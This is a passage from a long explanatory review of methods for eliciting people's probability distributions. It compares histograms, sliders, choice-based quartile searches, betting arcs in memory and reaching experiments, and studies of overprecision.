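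The histograms from the two tools had peaks of similar height. People put an average of 42% of the probability in their fullest bin with the Distribution Builder and 43% with the sliders in Study 8, and 44% and 46% in Study 9. So the sliders' poorer match with stated confidence probably comes more from where people put the probability than from how tightly they concentrated it. Distribution Builder users were more likely to begin with the bin that ended up fullest (46% compared with 33% in Study 8). This fits the researchers' view that slider users often start at the bottom of the list.

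The order of the tasks is another problem, because people built the histogram before they stated their confidence. Hu and Simmons (2019), in *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, found in ten studies that building a histogram usually makes people more overconfident, the opposite of what they had expected. Someone who would have said he was 70% confident before building a histogram might say 80% afterwards. If his histogram also implies 80%, the two measures will agree even though the tool has changed his belief.

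### Bin ratings, guesses and comparisons

Franke, Dablander and colleagues (2016), in *What does the crowd believe?*, collected three measures from every participant. Twenty people answered eight questions about everyday quantities, such as the price of a watch, the temperature of coffee from a vending machine, and how many of 14 marbles thrown into a pool would sink. They did three tasks for each question:

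- They rated 15 bins with sliders that ran from "impossible" to "extremely likely".
- They used another slider to give a single number as their guess.
- They chose the more likely of two bins, five times with different pairs.

The guesses matched the average histograms fairly well. They looked like a sample from the average histogram, except that more of them were near the peak. People also seemed to favor round numbers. For example, more than 40% of participants guessed that the coffee was about 150°F.

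To compare the measures more formally, Franke and colleagues built a statistical model in which each person's belief is a noisy version of a belief typical of the group. The model then predicts how a belief produces an answer in each task. For the guesses, the probability of choosing bin *k* is proportional to

exp(*a* × *Pₖ*),

where *Pₖ* is the person's credence in that bin, and a larger *a* means that guesses fall more reliably in the most likely bin. The estimate of *a* was about 27. At that value, someone with 20% credence in one bin and 10% in another is about 15 times as likely to guess the first. If people guessed by drawing a single sample from their belief, as one version of the sampling account suggests, the ratio would be only 2 to 1. So the guesses in this experiment seem closer to the mode than to a random draw.

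The comparisons between bins were harder to reconcile with the ratings. On average, people gave similar ratings to the possibilities that 1, 5 or 10 of the marbles would sink, yet nearly everyone chose 5 over 1 and 10 over 5. Franke and colleagues suggest that people thought about the most likely outcome, usually that all 14 marbles would sink, and picked the number closer to it. Their final model uses this rule. They had first considered a formula in which the choice depends on the difference between the two credences, but it fitted the data badly.

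This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the claim that the measures agree, because the researchers changed the assumed link between beliefs and choices to fit the choices people made. A simpler explanation is also possible, because a forced choice shows which option a person thinks is more likely but not how much more likely. If everyone thinks that 10 marbles sinking is very slightly more likely than 5, they will all choose 10 but rate the two almost equally.

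On another marble question, the model wrongly predicted that almost everyone would think it more likely that one marble would sink than that none would. Franke and colleagues suggest that the question made people doubt that the marbles were normal, but that people still assumed all the marbles would behave alike, so if one might float, perhaps they all would. On this account, the ratings and the choices disagree because the second question changed people's belief, and both answers could be accurate.

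The researchers conclude that the average slider ratings are a practical approximation of what the group believes. But each person supplied 15 ratings per question and only one guess and five choices, so the belief that the model infers depends heavily on the same ratings it is supposed to check. This makes the conclusion easier to reach. The researchers consider whether the guesses had too little influence on the inferred belief.

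The study's design is suitable for testing whether each person's answers agree with one another, but Franke and colleagues used it mainly to study the group. They checked how well the model fitted individuals only for the slider ratings, where it fitted poorly for two people who put practically all the probability on every marble sinking. The reported results don't show how often a person's guess or choices contradicted their own histogram.

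### Finding a median and quartiles through choices

Besides showing which of two bins a person thinks is more likely, choices can reveal her median. A researcher moves a dividing line until the person has trouble choosing between the two sides. This doesn't require the person to state a probability or the researcher to assume one.

Goldfayn-Frank, Kieren and Trautmann, in *A Choice-Based Approach to the Measurement of Inflation Expectations*, describe a survey method that works this way. It begins by asking for the lowest and highest rates of inflation that the person considers possible, with "almost no chance" of a rate outside them. In their example, an imaginary respondent answers 0% and 20%. The software then offers her a series of choices:

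| What the software is looking for | Ranges she compares | Range she thinks more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0–10% or 10–20% | 10–20% |
| | 0–15% or 15–20% | 0–15% |
| | 0–12.5% or 12.5–20% | 0–12.5% |
| Lower quartile | 0–5.63% or 5.63–11.25% | 5.63–11.25% |
| | 0–8.44% or 8.44–11.25% | 0–8.44% |
| Upper quartile | 11.25–15.63% or 15.63–20% | 11.25–15.63% |
| | 11.25–13.44% or 13.44–20% | 11.25–13.44% |

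Her first choice shows that her median is above 10%, so the software tries the midpoint between 10% and 20%. Her next two choices show that her median is below 15% and then below 12.5%. The next midpoint would be 11.25%, which is less than 1.5 points from the last one, so the software stops and records 11.25% as her median.

The quartiles come from splitting each half again. Half of her belief lies between 0 and 11.25%, so the value that divides this range into two equally likely parts has a quarter of her belief below it. The software records this lower quartile as 7.03% and uses the same method to get 12.34% for the upper one.

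If all her choices are correct, her true median could be anywhere between 10% and 12.5%. More choices would narrow it down, but they would also become harder. As the two ranges become closer to equally likely, people may start to answer at random. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues suggest that a survey could let respondents say that both ranges seem equally likely.

An early mistake affects everything that follows. Suppose the respondent's belief is a normal curve centred on 8% with a standard deviation of 4 points, but she picks the wrong range in the first choice. The software will then never try a median below 10%. If her later choices match those in the table, it records a median of 11.25%. It then looks for the quartiles on either side of that wrong median. Even if she answers perfectly from that point on, it would put them at about 6.9% and 13.0%, when her real quartiles are 5.3% and 10.7%.

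Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues say that higher precision can reduce such errors by letting the process move back towards the true value. Here it would correct only part of the error, because extra choices would bring the recorded median down to 10% but not to 8%. Repeating the first choice later in the survey would be a better check.

Quartiles also don't show how belief is spread within each quarter. Researchers often assume it is spread evenly, which gives this respondent a standard deviation of 4.9 points. But she may have named 20% as the maximum because she couldn't rule it out, while thinking anything above 15% very unlikely. If her top quarter lies between 12.34% and 15%, the standard deviation is 4.0 points. Asking her to split that quarter again would show which description is closer. The researchers recommend such extra questions when a quarter is very wide.

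### When the choices are bets

A participant who is only asked which range is more likely loses nothing by answering carelessly. A researcher can give participants a reason to take care by turning the ranges into bets. For example, a participant can choose between winning $10 if inflation is below 10% and winning $10 if it is above 10%.

Her attitude to risk shouldn't affect this choice. Both bets pay either $10 or nothing, so a cautious person and a gambler should each pick the one that is more likely to pay. This is an advantage over methods that compare a bet with a guaranteed payment.

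To see why, suppose the woman from the dementia example has 40% credence that the true share is below 20%. A bet that pays $10 if she is right has an expected value of $4. But she dislikes risk, and the value she gets from *x* dollars is √*x*. The bet is worth 0.4 × √10 to her, or about 1.26, which is the value she would get from a certain $1.60. A researcher who divides $1.60 by $10 would conclude that her credence is 16% instead of 40%.

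Another method replaces the certain payment with a lottery that has known odds. The researcher finds the chance of winning $10 at which the woman is indifferent between the lottery and the bet on dementia, and treats that chance as her credence. Risk aversion doesn't affect the result because both options have the same prize. However, many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, which is called ambiguity aversion. The woman might consider a lottery with a 35% chance as good as the bet that the share is below 20%, and one with a 55% chance as good as the bet that it is above. The two recorded credences then add up to 90%. The missing 10 percentage points reflect her dislike of unknown odds, but the total doesn't show how much that dislike lowered each credence.

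Choosing between two bets on the same quantity avoids this problem only if the person feels equally ignorant about both sides. A man may know what usually happens when inflation is low, but have no idea how high a crisis could push it. If he avoids the bet on high inflation for that reason, the software will record a median below the one he believes. He may also avoid that bet because $10 buys less if inflation turns out to be high.

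People can also prefer a bet because they like having control over the outcome. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, studied the method that compares bets with lotteries, using bets on the participants' own ability. They found that this preference led people to report beliefs about themselves that were 18% higher than their true beliefs. This bias could matter a lot when someone draws a range for their own performance, but it matters less for dementia or inflation, which participants can't control.

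*Belief Elicitation Using Binary-Choice Lists* analyses methods that infer beliefs from a series of choices between pairs of bets. It shows that several existing methods need only fairly weak assumptions about people's preferences, and that no other method can obtain the same information with weaker ones. Bets can therefore be a useful check on a drawn range, but they don't measure belief directly, because inferring a belief from choices always requires some assumptions.

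### Do people recognise their own answers?

Another way to compare two reports is to show people what their first answers imply and ask whether they agree. In *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, six experts each answered two questions using both a histogram and a "hybrid" method. Every expert said the smooth curves fitted to their answers were accurate and needed no adjustment. Audio recordings provided some independent support. One expert who was hesitant about the value asked for a "broad range, really", while very confident experts didn't want their distributions to be too wide.

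Unanimous approval is weak evidence because the experts knew the curves came from their own answers and may have approved anything that looked roughly right. The evidence would be stronger if some experts had rejected a curve, or if the researchers had included a deliberately widened one to see whether anyone objected.

Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues used a stronger version of this test in a US survey. They compared their choice-based method with the usual format, in which respondents assign probabilities to bins of possible inflation rates. The software calculated each person's median and probability of deflation (falling prices) from the answers they had just given. It then showed them these numbers without saying where they came from, and asked whether they agreed with each one or thought it should be higher or lower.

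More people agreed with the numbers from the choice-based method than with those from the bins. As in the studies by Hu and Simmons, each person's answers were compared with their own later judgement, but different people used each method. People's disagreements suggested that the bins had overstated the probability of deflation and that the choices had slightly understated it.

An experiment in which the true distribution was known found the same pattern. Participants drew positive and negative numbers from one of two distributions and reported what they had learned with one of the methods. The choice-based method was closer to the true mean and standard deviation. It underestimated the probability of a negative number, while the bins strongly overestimated it. This makes it more likely that people in the survey were correcting errors in the recorded distributions rather than changing their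 minds.

The numbers may not have been as anonymous as the researchers intended, since someone who has just made several choices close to 11% could easily recognise 11.25%. But recognition would not explain why people disagreed with their numbers in a consistent direction, or why that direction matched the errors in the experiment.

### What agreement can hide

When a person's two reports conflict, we can conclude that at least one is wrong only if the belief did not change between them. The marbles and the overconfidence studies suggest that the first measurement, or the second question, can change the belief.

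Researchers can test whether one measure affects the other by randising their order. If people who build a histogram first later state higher confidence than people who state their confidence first, the histogram has probably affected the belief or the way they report it. Researchers can also repeat each measure to estimate its random error. Suppose there are two tools, and the range widths from each correlate at only 0.6 when people use it twice. Even if both tools measure the same thing, random error limits the expected correlation between them to about 0.6. A researcher who finds a correlation of 0.5 without knowing this could wrongly conclude that the tools measure different beliefs.

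The two measures may agree because people remember their first answer. Putting days between the tasks or changing the format makes this less likely, but a longer gap also gives people more time to learn something new.

Both tools may also distort a person's belief in the same way. *Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) shows that people's reports depend on an uninformative default created by the question's design. This happened in laboratory tasks, sports betting and official surveys of inflation expectations, and paying people for accuracy didn't prevent it.

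Two tools that draw people towards the same default could therefore agree while both are wrong. Suppose each has seven bins and draws people towards an even spread, so that the recorded histogram is 70% the person's belief and 30% a flat distribution. Someone with 60% credence in the top bin would record 46% there with both tools. Neither repeating the measures nor comparing them within each person would reveal the problem. Changing the number of bins in one tool might, because an even spread would then put a different share in each bin.

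Agreement between two methods is more convincing when they tend to err in opposite directions. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues found that bins overstate the probability of outcomes such as deflation and that choices understate it. If both methods gave the same probability for one person, a shared bias would therefore be unlikely to explain the match. If they gave different probabilities, the person's actual credence would probably lie between the two. Two kinds of histogram that are both filled from the lowest bin upwards could share a bias, so agreement between them is weaker evidence.

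### A drawn range against choices

None of these studies had the same people drag the ends of a range and then make bets that would reveal their credences. Karduni and colleagues came closest when they compared a drawn cone with a hundred choices between lines, but those choices weren't bets.

The inflation method already collects much of what such a test would need. Each person gives a range with "almost no chance" of a value outside it, and then makes choices that reveal quartiles. If the belief is roughly normal, a researcher can work out what coverage the person's range has:

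*z* = 0.67 × *w* / *q*,

where *w* is half the width of the range, *q* is half the distance between the quartiles, and *z* is again the number of standard deviations from the centre to each end of the range. For the imaginary respondent, *w* is 10 and *q* is about 2.7, so *z* is about 2.5 and the range contains roughly 99% of her belief. Another person could give the same range but have quartiles at 4% and 16%. Then *z* would be about 1.1 and the coverage only 74%. Software that assumed 95% for both would make the first person's curve too wide and the second's too narrow.

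This calculation is attractive because it estimates each person's coverage without asking for a probability. But in the inflation method, the choices depend on the range, because its ends determine the first values people compare. Someone who sets the maximum too high therefore also starts the search for the median in the wrong place.

The dementia question would allow a cleaner test, because the choices could start from 0 and 100% for everyone. The software recorded a curve for the woman with quartiles of about 20% and 27%. If the choices she made on another day gave quartiles of 17% and 32%, then her range of 15% to 33% contains only slightly more than half of her belief, and the curve is less than half as wide as it should be.

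## Memory and movement experiments in which the range is a bet

In the inflation survey, people gave a range and then made separate choices that revealed which values they thought more likely. Some psychologists who study memory and movement combine the two steps by making the range a bet. A participant draws an arc or a circle and earns points only if the true value falls inside it, with fewer points for a larger shape. This gives the participant a reason to think about the width without anyone having to mention a probability.

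Honig, Ma and Fougnie (2020), in *Humans incorporate trial-to-trial working memory uncertainty into rewarded decisions*, used this method to study working memory, which holds information for a few seconds. Four coloured dots appeared for a tenth of a second. A second later, participants had to recall the colour of one of them and pick it on a wheel of 360 gradually changing colours. They then stretched an arc equally far to both sides of their answer. If the true colour was inside the arc, they earned

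points = 100 × (1 − *A*/180),

where *A* is the arc's half-width, the distance in degrees from its middle to either end. A miss earned nothing. An arc with a half-width of 18 degrees could therefore earn 90 points, and a semicircle 50.

Twelve people completed an average of about 1,200 trials each over four sessions. Their points affected a small cash bonus and how soon they could finish.

### Which arc earns the most?

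Suppose a man's errors follow a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of *σ* degrees, and he knows this. His expected score is

100 × (1 − *A*/180) × (2Φ(*A*/*σ*) − 1),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its centre. The last factor is his chance of a hit. A wider arc raises that chance but lowers the reward, and his expected score is highest when

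(180 − *A*) × 2φ(*A*/*σ*)/*σ* = 2Φ(*A*/*σ*) − 1,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Solving this for several values of *σ* gives:

| Standard deviation of his errors | Best half-width | Chance of a hit | Standard deviation recorded if software assumes 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 13° | 99% | 6.5° |
| 20° | 38° | 94% | 19° |
| 40° | 58° | 85% | 30° |
| No memory of the colour | 90° | 50% | 46° |

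When his error doubles from 20 to 40 degrees, his best arc grows by only about half. To keep a 94% chance of a hit, he would need a half-width of 76 degrees. But at that width, an extra degree adds only half as much to his chance of a hit as it did at 38 degrees when his error was 20, and a hit earns 58 points instead of 79. He therefore scores better with a narrower arc, even though it misses more often.

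So even if everyone plays perfectly, the arcs don't have a fixed coverage. Software that treated each arc as a 95% interval would record the 20-degree error about correctly, but the 40-degree error as 30 degrees.

A researcher who knows the payment rule can solve the equation in reverse to infer an error of 40 degrees from a half-width of 58. This works only if the participant cares only about their average score. If they dislike risk and value points by their square root, their best half-width for a 20-degree error is 44 degrees, from which the researcher would infer an error of 25. Honig and colleagues allowed for this by estimating each person's attitude to risk along with the quality of their memory.

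Under this rule, a participant could also choose a width well off the best one without noticing any loss. With a 20-degree error, the best arc earns about 74 points on average, while half-widths of 30 and 50 degrees still earn 72 and 71.

A different scoring rule would give every arc the same coverage. Suppose a participant loses one point for each degree of the arc's width, and 40 points for each degree by which the colour falls outside it. Moving one end outwards by a degree always loses a point, but saves 40 if the colour lies beyond that end. This raises the average score as long as the chance of the colour lying there is more than one in 40. A participant who wants the best average score should therefore leave 2.5% of their belief outside each end, however unsure they are. This rule is harder to explain, though, and attitudes to risk would still affect the width.

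### Did the arcs track memory from trial to trial?

Participants tended to draw wider arcs on trials where their answers were further off. The average correlation between arc size and error was 0.31.

This is stronger evidence than it sounds, because even ideal arcs would not correlate closely with individual errors. A blurry memory sometimes produces an accurate answer by luck. If half of a person's memories were typically off by 20 degrees and half by 40, and the person drew the ideal arc every time, the correlation would still be only about 0.35.

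Honig and colleagues used simulations to test whether people could have managed this without any sense of how good a particular memory was. For example, someone who knows that pinks are hard to remember could draw a wide arc for every pink. In simulation, this strategy produced a correlation of about 0.01. Strategies based on how varied the four colours were, or on how close the nearest other colour was, produced no higher correlations.

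Another possibility is that people notice only complete failures, such as blinking when the dots appear. To test this, the researchers compared three main models:

- People know how precise each memory is and choose the arc accordingly.
- People know when they have missed the dots entirely, but otherwise assume the same precision every time.
- People can also tell good memories from bad ones, but make no finer distinction.

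The first model best predicted the trials that weren't used to fit the models. Its advantage over the other two was modest, at 7.8 and 9.1 units of log-likelihood (a measure of how probable a model makes the data) over several hundred trials. Honig and colleagues didn't test models with slightly finer distinctions, such as four or five levels of precision. There is good evidence that people have some access to the quality of each memory, but weaker evidence that this access is continuous.

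Another result bears more directly on whether a reported shape matches a belief. In half of the sessions, the colours clustered around one hue with a standard deviation of 60 degrees, and participants trained extensively on this pattern. When asked about its width, they gave 52 degrees on average. But according to the model that best fitted their answers and arcs, they acted as if the width were 112 degrees, more than twice what they reported. People may know the pattern but make little use of it when answering, or the model may be wrong about how they combine it with memory. In either case, a researcher who had only the reported width would have predicted their behaviour badly.

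### Six bets on one memory

A symmetric arc can't show that a person thinks a colour was probably pink but, if not, more likely purple than orange. In *Probabilistic and rich individual working memories revealed by a betting game*, Jabar, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2023) let people show this by placing six bets on each remembered colour. Each bet was a small bell curve, and the first was twice as tall as the others. The six curves added up to a profile on the screen, and participants earned points in proportion to its height at the true colour. They could stack their bets for a tall, narrow profile or spread them out for a low, wide one.

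In the main experiment, 34 people each did 150 trials with five colours to remember. When their first bet was further off, they tended to spread the rest more widely (an average correlation of 0.39). Later bets were slightly less accurate, with the average error rising from 31.0 degrees for the first bet to 32.5 for the sixth. But the average position of all six bets was off by only 28.3 degrees. The second bet was on the same side of the first as the true colour 58% of the time.

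So people knew something about the colour that their first answer left out. Unsteady hands can't explain much of the improvement, because averaging helped by less than one degree when the colours stayed on the screen. Expecting more bets also doesn't seem to have made people careless with the first one, because the results were similar in another experiment where they didn't know whether a trial would allow one bet or six.

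The profiles were lopsided around the first bet. On average, 66% of a profile lay on the side with more bets, compared with 57% when the researchers assigned the later bets to random sides. A symmetric memory could produce this result, so it doesn't show that the memories themselves were skewed. If each bet is a fresh sample from a bell-shaped memory, the first will often land to one side of the centre, and most of the later bets will then fall on the side of the first bet towards the centre. Jabar and colleagues accept that independent samples could explain their findings.

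The game also allows profiles with more than one peak, and the best trials to check for them are those where someone reports the colour of the wrong dot. A person torn between two dots should put some bets on each colour. On these trials, the profiles were somewhat higher at the true colour than at a point equally far from the first bet on the other side, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). The difference was clearer on trials that looked like pure guesses. This suggests that some people who seem to be guessing still remember something about the right colour, but it is weak evidence for memories with two peaks.

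The payment rule makes it harder to read the profiles as beliefs. Suppose a woman is 60% sure that a dot was pink and 40% sure that it was green, and a profile with everything on one colour earns 100 points when that colour is right. Betting everything on pink earns her 60 points on average, while splitting the height 60 to 40 to match her beliefs earns only 52. Jabar and colleagues recognised this and made stacked bets slightly less valuable, but the highest possible score still came from putting all six bets on the true colour. People who spread their bets were probably following the instructions, which told them to do so according to how certain they were. The logarithmic rule in ELI, by contrast, is designed to reward profiles that match people's beliefs.

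Zhou, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic working memory representations in human cortex guide behavior*, compared people's bets with their brain activity rather than with a further report. Twelve people remembered the direction in which dots were moving and placed six bets on it while a scanner recorded activity in areas involved in vision and memory. Software converted the activity on each trial into a probability distribution over all possible directions. The researchers then flipped each distribution around its mean, which reverses any skew but leaves the centre and width unchanged. In every area they examined except one in the frontal lobe, the original distribution gave more probability to the directions people bet on than the flipped one did.

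Zhou and colleagues conclude that the brain stores a whole distribution, including its skew, and that people use it when they bet. If so, a symmetric arc discards part of what a person knows. However, the distribution that software computes from the brain scans also reflects the software's uncertainty about what the person has in mind. If someone remembered only one direction, good software would still tend to give that direction more probability than its mirror image. The match between this distribution and the bets is therefore consistent with a skewed belief but doesn't establish one.

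### Circles around a reach

People can also be unsure about what they have just done. In *Feeling lucky?* (Fassold, Locke and Landy, 2023), 16 people reached for a target without seeing their hand. On two trials out of three, they then saw where they had landed. On the third, they set the size of a circle around the target and earned points if it included the place they had touched. The smallest circles earned ten points, and larger ones earned fewer, down to zero at a radius of 70 mm.

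The circle was centred on the target, not on where the person thought their hand had landed. Someone certain that she landed 40 mm to the left should still draw a large circle, so its size reflects both how far she thinks she missed and how unsure she is.

Participants missed the target by an average of 21 mm, set an average radius of 27 mm and captured 75% of their landing points. The capture rate depends on the payment rule, so it need not reflect a habit of giving 75% ranges. Someone with typical errors who sets the same circle every time would earn the most points with a radius of roughly 30 mm, which captures a little over 80% of landing points. A 27 mm circle earns almost as many points. On average, then, participants set close to the best radius, but when they missed the target by more than 40 mm, their circles almost never captured the landing point.

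Participants differed widely in ways the averages don't show. To set the circle, a participant can use general knowledge of how accurately they reach. They can also use proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, to judge how that particular reach went. Fassold and colleagues fitted models of these strategies to each person's data. Five people seemed to use both kinds of information, and one seemed to use only proprioception. The other ten seemed to rely only on general knowledge of their accuracy, and to vary the circle only because they set it imprecisely.

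In a separate task, those ten pointed to where they thought their hand had landed, and all of them could make some use of proprioception, the sense of where the hand is. People who ignored it when setting the circle usually had a less reliable sense of hand position, so they had less to gain from using it. In a simulation, ignoring it reduced the score of a person with good proprioception by about 18% and the score of a person with poor proprioception by about 10%. The circles were therefore sensible bets for many of them, but incomplete reports of what they knew. If one of these people had set a single circle, a researcher would have learned how accurate they generally thought they were and almost nothing about that reach.

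People seem to use proprioception more when their past accuracy is a poor guide. In *Sensorimotor confidence during explicit motor adaptation*, Evans and Landy (2025) had 16 people reach through targets and set an arc around each target before a dot showed the direction of their reach. For about half of each block of 100 trials, the researchers rotated the dot by 20 degrees. Participants knew this would happen, but not when, in which direction or by how much. They earned points when the arc captured the dot, so they had to judge the rotation as well as their own movement.

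After an initial adjustment, the arcs were more than 80% wider during the rotation than before it. Participants learned to aim to one side to compensate, but their arcs stayed wide for as long as the rotation lasted. For 15 of the 16, the best-fitting model included proprioception. The contrast with the earlier experiment is confounded, however, because these participants kept their hand where the reach ended while they set the arc, whereas the earlier participants had already moved theirs back. The model comparison was also close for four people.

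People reached less consistently during the rotation, so wider arcs made sense. But under this payment rule, a person's error would have to rise from 3 degrees to about 10 before the best arc became 80% wider, and Evans and Landy describe the loss of accuracy as small. People may have been responding to the task's difficulty, or to the mismatch between the dot and where they felt their hand was, rather than to how often they would miss.

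### Comparing a range with the same person's errors

A man who draws a 38-degree arc and misses by 50 degrees may have been unlucky. But after hundreds of trials, a researcher can measure his errors on all the trials where he drew arcs of about that width. If those errors have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, his arcs match his accuracy. The researcher can check this without assuming that the man is as accurate as other people.

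Jabar and colleagues aligned the trials on the true colour, averaged each person's profiles and compared the result with the spread of that person's first-bet errors. The two were statistically indistinguishable for 31 of 34 people. This match is not good evidence of calibration, because someone who stacked all six bets on one colour every time would also produce it. Each narrow profile would be as far from the true colour as the answer was, so averaging them would reproduce the spread of errors almost exactly. To test whether the profiles have the right width, a researcher has to measure each one from the person's own answer.

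In *Continuous Evolution of Statistical Estimators for Optimal Decision-Making* (Saunders and Vijayakumar, 2012), fourteen people watched blurry clusters of dots jump about along the line of their forearm for about four seconds and tried to track the average position. They first indicated only this average, which let the researchers measure each person's typical error at three levels of jumpiness. They then used the gap between their thumb and forefinger to show a window in which they believed the average lay. The researchers set the scoring separately for each person so that the best window was twice as wide as that person's typical error. If the errors were normally distributed, such a window would contain the true average about 58% of the time.

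People opened their fingers wider when the dots were jumpier or when the researchers shifted some of the dots to one side. But in 96% of the results the opening was too wide, by an amount that varied greatly from person to person. To fit the data, the researchers had to add a constant safety margin for each person.

This is the opposite of the overprecision that researchers usually find with general-knowledge questions, but it doesn't show that these people thought they were less accurate than they were. Nobody told them the exact payment rule, so they had to learn the best width from their scores. A person who judged her own accuracy perfectly could still have left the window too wide because she thought a miss would lower her score more than it did.

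The same ambiguity arises when arcs are too narrow. Suppose a man's errors on the colour wheel have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, but he usually draws a half-width of 25. He may think the standard deviation is only about 11, which would make 25 the best choice. Or he may know how inaccurate he is and enjoy gambling for a high score. The researcher can't tell which is true from his errors alone, but changing the payments might help. His belief about his memory shouldn't depend on what a hit is worth, so if his arcs under two payment rules imply different beliefs, the researcher has misjudged how he chooses his bets.

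### From a thousand trials to one question

The woman who drew a range of 15% to 33% for dementia answered that question only once, so her error has no spread. Researchers can't get one by asking again, because she would remember her answer. They could pool her errors on many factual questions, but she may know a lot about some subjects and nothing about others. A range that suits her average accuracy could be much too narrow for dementia.

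Participants in these experiments also had practice with feedback, which the woman does not have. Those in the reaching experiments saw where they had landed hundreds of times, and those in the betting game saw their score after every trial. They could learn what width scored well without using any belief about the particular colour or reach, as the ten people with nearly constant circles may have done.

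A hazy memory of a colour can feel hazy, and its errors usually scatter to both sides of the truth. But someone who has confused the rate of dementia in care homes with the rate among all older people will be wrong in one direction, and may not feel uncertain about the figure. A person who can draw a wide arc for a blurry memory may still be unable to spot this sort of mistake.

Finally, her slider had no reward for a hit and no penalty for width, so a researcher cannot calculate the best width for her range. For the colour arcs, a researcher can calculate one from a person's errors and see how far the person departs from it.

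## Tests against true answers

Researchers can measure one person's errors on a colour wheel hundreds of times. But they usually get only a few answers per person to factual questions, so they pool the answers and check how often the recorded distributions fit the true answers.

The 48 students in *Deliberation in Guesstimation*, who typed a best guess and used a slider to widen a normal curve around it, answered at most six questions each. One was how many people in Dhaka use a smartphone. The students had eight minutes per question and could search the internet, but the researchers had checked that the answers weren't directly available there. They scored each curve with

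*z* = (*m* − *x*)/*s*,

where *m* is the student's best guess, *x* is the true value and *s* is the standard deviation of the curve. If a student guesses 370 with a standard deviation of 50 and the truth is 520, her score is −3. For calibrated curves, the scores would follow a standard normal distribution, with 10% of them below −1.28 and 10% above 1.28. The students' scores did not.

This test is harsh on the students because most of them erred in the same direction on some questions, and people can't correct for a bias they don't know they have. So the researchers also scored each curve against the group's median guess. If the median in the example is 400, the student's score is only −0.6.

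The curves were much too narrow even by this more forgiving standard. Their 10th percentile had 42% of the scores below it, and their 90th percentile had 68%. The range between the two should have held 80% of the scores but held only 26%. If the guesses were scattered around the median in a bell shape, the curves would have had to be almost four times as wide to match.

### How much of this could the slider explain?

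The researchers think their method very likely added to the apparent overconfidence. Some students had trouble matching the width of the curve to their confidence, especially when the answer was a very large number. People in the pilot studies had trouble with log-normal curves, which have a long upper tail, and with the logarithmic scale.

Random slips with the slider can't explain much. Even if they often made a curve two or three times too wide or too narrow, equally often in each direction, roughly 70% of the scores would still fall in the central band. For only 26% to fall there, most of the curves have to be too narrow.

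Misreading the picture could do that. If a student matches the visible ends of the curve to a range she is 80% sure contains the true answer, she records less than half the spread she means. If every student had done this, beliefs that were too narrow by a factor of less than two would have been enough to produce the 26%.

The ordinary scale also penalises low guesses. Suppose the median guess is 600, and two students are each out by a factor of three. One guesses 200 with a standard deviation of 100, and the other guesses 1,800 with a standard deviation of 900. Each standard deviation is half the guess, but the first student scores −4 and the second only 1.3. Some of the real scores were so low that the researchers left them off their graph.

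The students may still have been very overconfident. The researchers cite evidence that people overestimate their performance when they can use the internet, and on average these students stopped after less than five of their eight minutes. But the scores can't be used to tell overconfidence apart from misreading the curve.

### Rating bins instead of giving a range

If the response format causes part of the problem, a different format should reduce it. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) asked people to estimate the probability that the answer fell in each of a set of bins, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Software then calculated a 90% range by starting with the most probable bin and adding neighbouring bins, including part of the last one, until the total reached 90%. The researchers compared these ranges with 90% ranges that people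 stated directly.

| What people estimated | People | Stated ranges that contained the answer | Ranges from bins that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature in Pittsburgh, a month ahead | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| High temperature in Washington, a month ahead | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The bins did better every time, and in the first experiment they removed the overprecision almost completely. The improvement came from wider ranges, since the midpoints were not significantly closer to the truth. For the presidents, the ranges from bins were 36 years wide, compared with 18 for the stated ranges.

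A wide range can contain the true answer when the person knows little about the subject. Someone who spreads her ratings evenly over the ten decades of the century gets a 90-year range, which is close to perfectly calibrated even if she has never heard of any of the presidents. In the Washington experiment, people could guess well from the bins alone, because both scales were centred on about 35°F and the actual temperatures were between 31 and 40°F. Haran and colleagues recognised this problem and chose the presidents partly because their election years are spread across the whole scale.

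The Washington experiment also shows that the design of the bins affects the recorded belief. People who saw 20 bins put some probability in 6.4 of them on average, while those who saw 10 bins used 4.2. On a scale of the same length, each of the 20 bins is half as wide, so the first group's answers covered only about three quarters as wide a range of temperatures as the second group's. As with the Distribution Builder and bin sliders, at least one version must have changed people's beliefs or recorded them wrongly, even though both did better than the stated ranges.

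### Does building a histogram make people less sure?

Haran and colleagues thought the bins worked by making people consider values they would otherwise have ignored. If so, people should become less confident in their best guess. Hu and Simmons tested this in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, which reports the ten preregistered studies mentioned earlier, with about 11,000 people. They found that people usually became more confident.

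They objected that the earlier experiments had measured the two groups' confidence in different ways, one from a histogram and the other from a stated range. Someone who sees a row of empty bins may feel she should put something in each, even those she thinks are impossible. Small amounts added this way can greatly widen the calculated range. Suppose she puts 60% in one ten-point bin and 20% in each of its neighbours. The software gives her a 90% range of 25 points. If she moves 14% out of the middle bin and puts 2% in each of the seven other bins, the range doubles to 50 points.

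There is good evidence that people do this. In two of the studies, some participants first ticked every bin that might contain the answer and then built a histogram on the next page. More than 60% of them gave probability to bins they hadn't ticked. A few may have left a bin unticked because they thought it very unlikely rather than impossible, but for the others the histogram contradicts what they had just reported.

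In an experiment in the paper's supplement, Hu and Simmons had 959 people build histograms about other people's preferences and then state a 90% range for the same quantity. The histograms implied ranges averaging 39.7 percentage points wide, but the stated ranges averaged 29.3 points. Coarse bins could cause some of this gap even if nobody padded their histogram. A woman who is sure the answer is between 45% and 55%, and thinks every value in between is equally likely, has a 90% range of 9 points. If she has to split her belief between a bin for 41–50% and one for 51–60%, the software calculates a range of 18 points.

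The experiment also tested a claim by Haran and colleagues that rating bins teaches people to give wider ranges afterwards. In their study, stated ranges averaged 20.8 years among people who had already used the bins for other presidents and 15.6 years among those who hadn't. Hu and Simmons found no such effect. People who hadn't built a histogram stated ranges of 29.5 points, almost the same width as the ranges from people who had.

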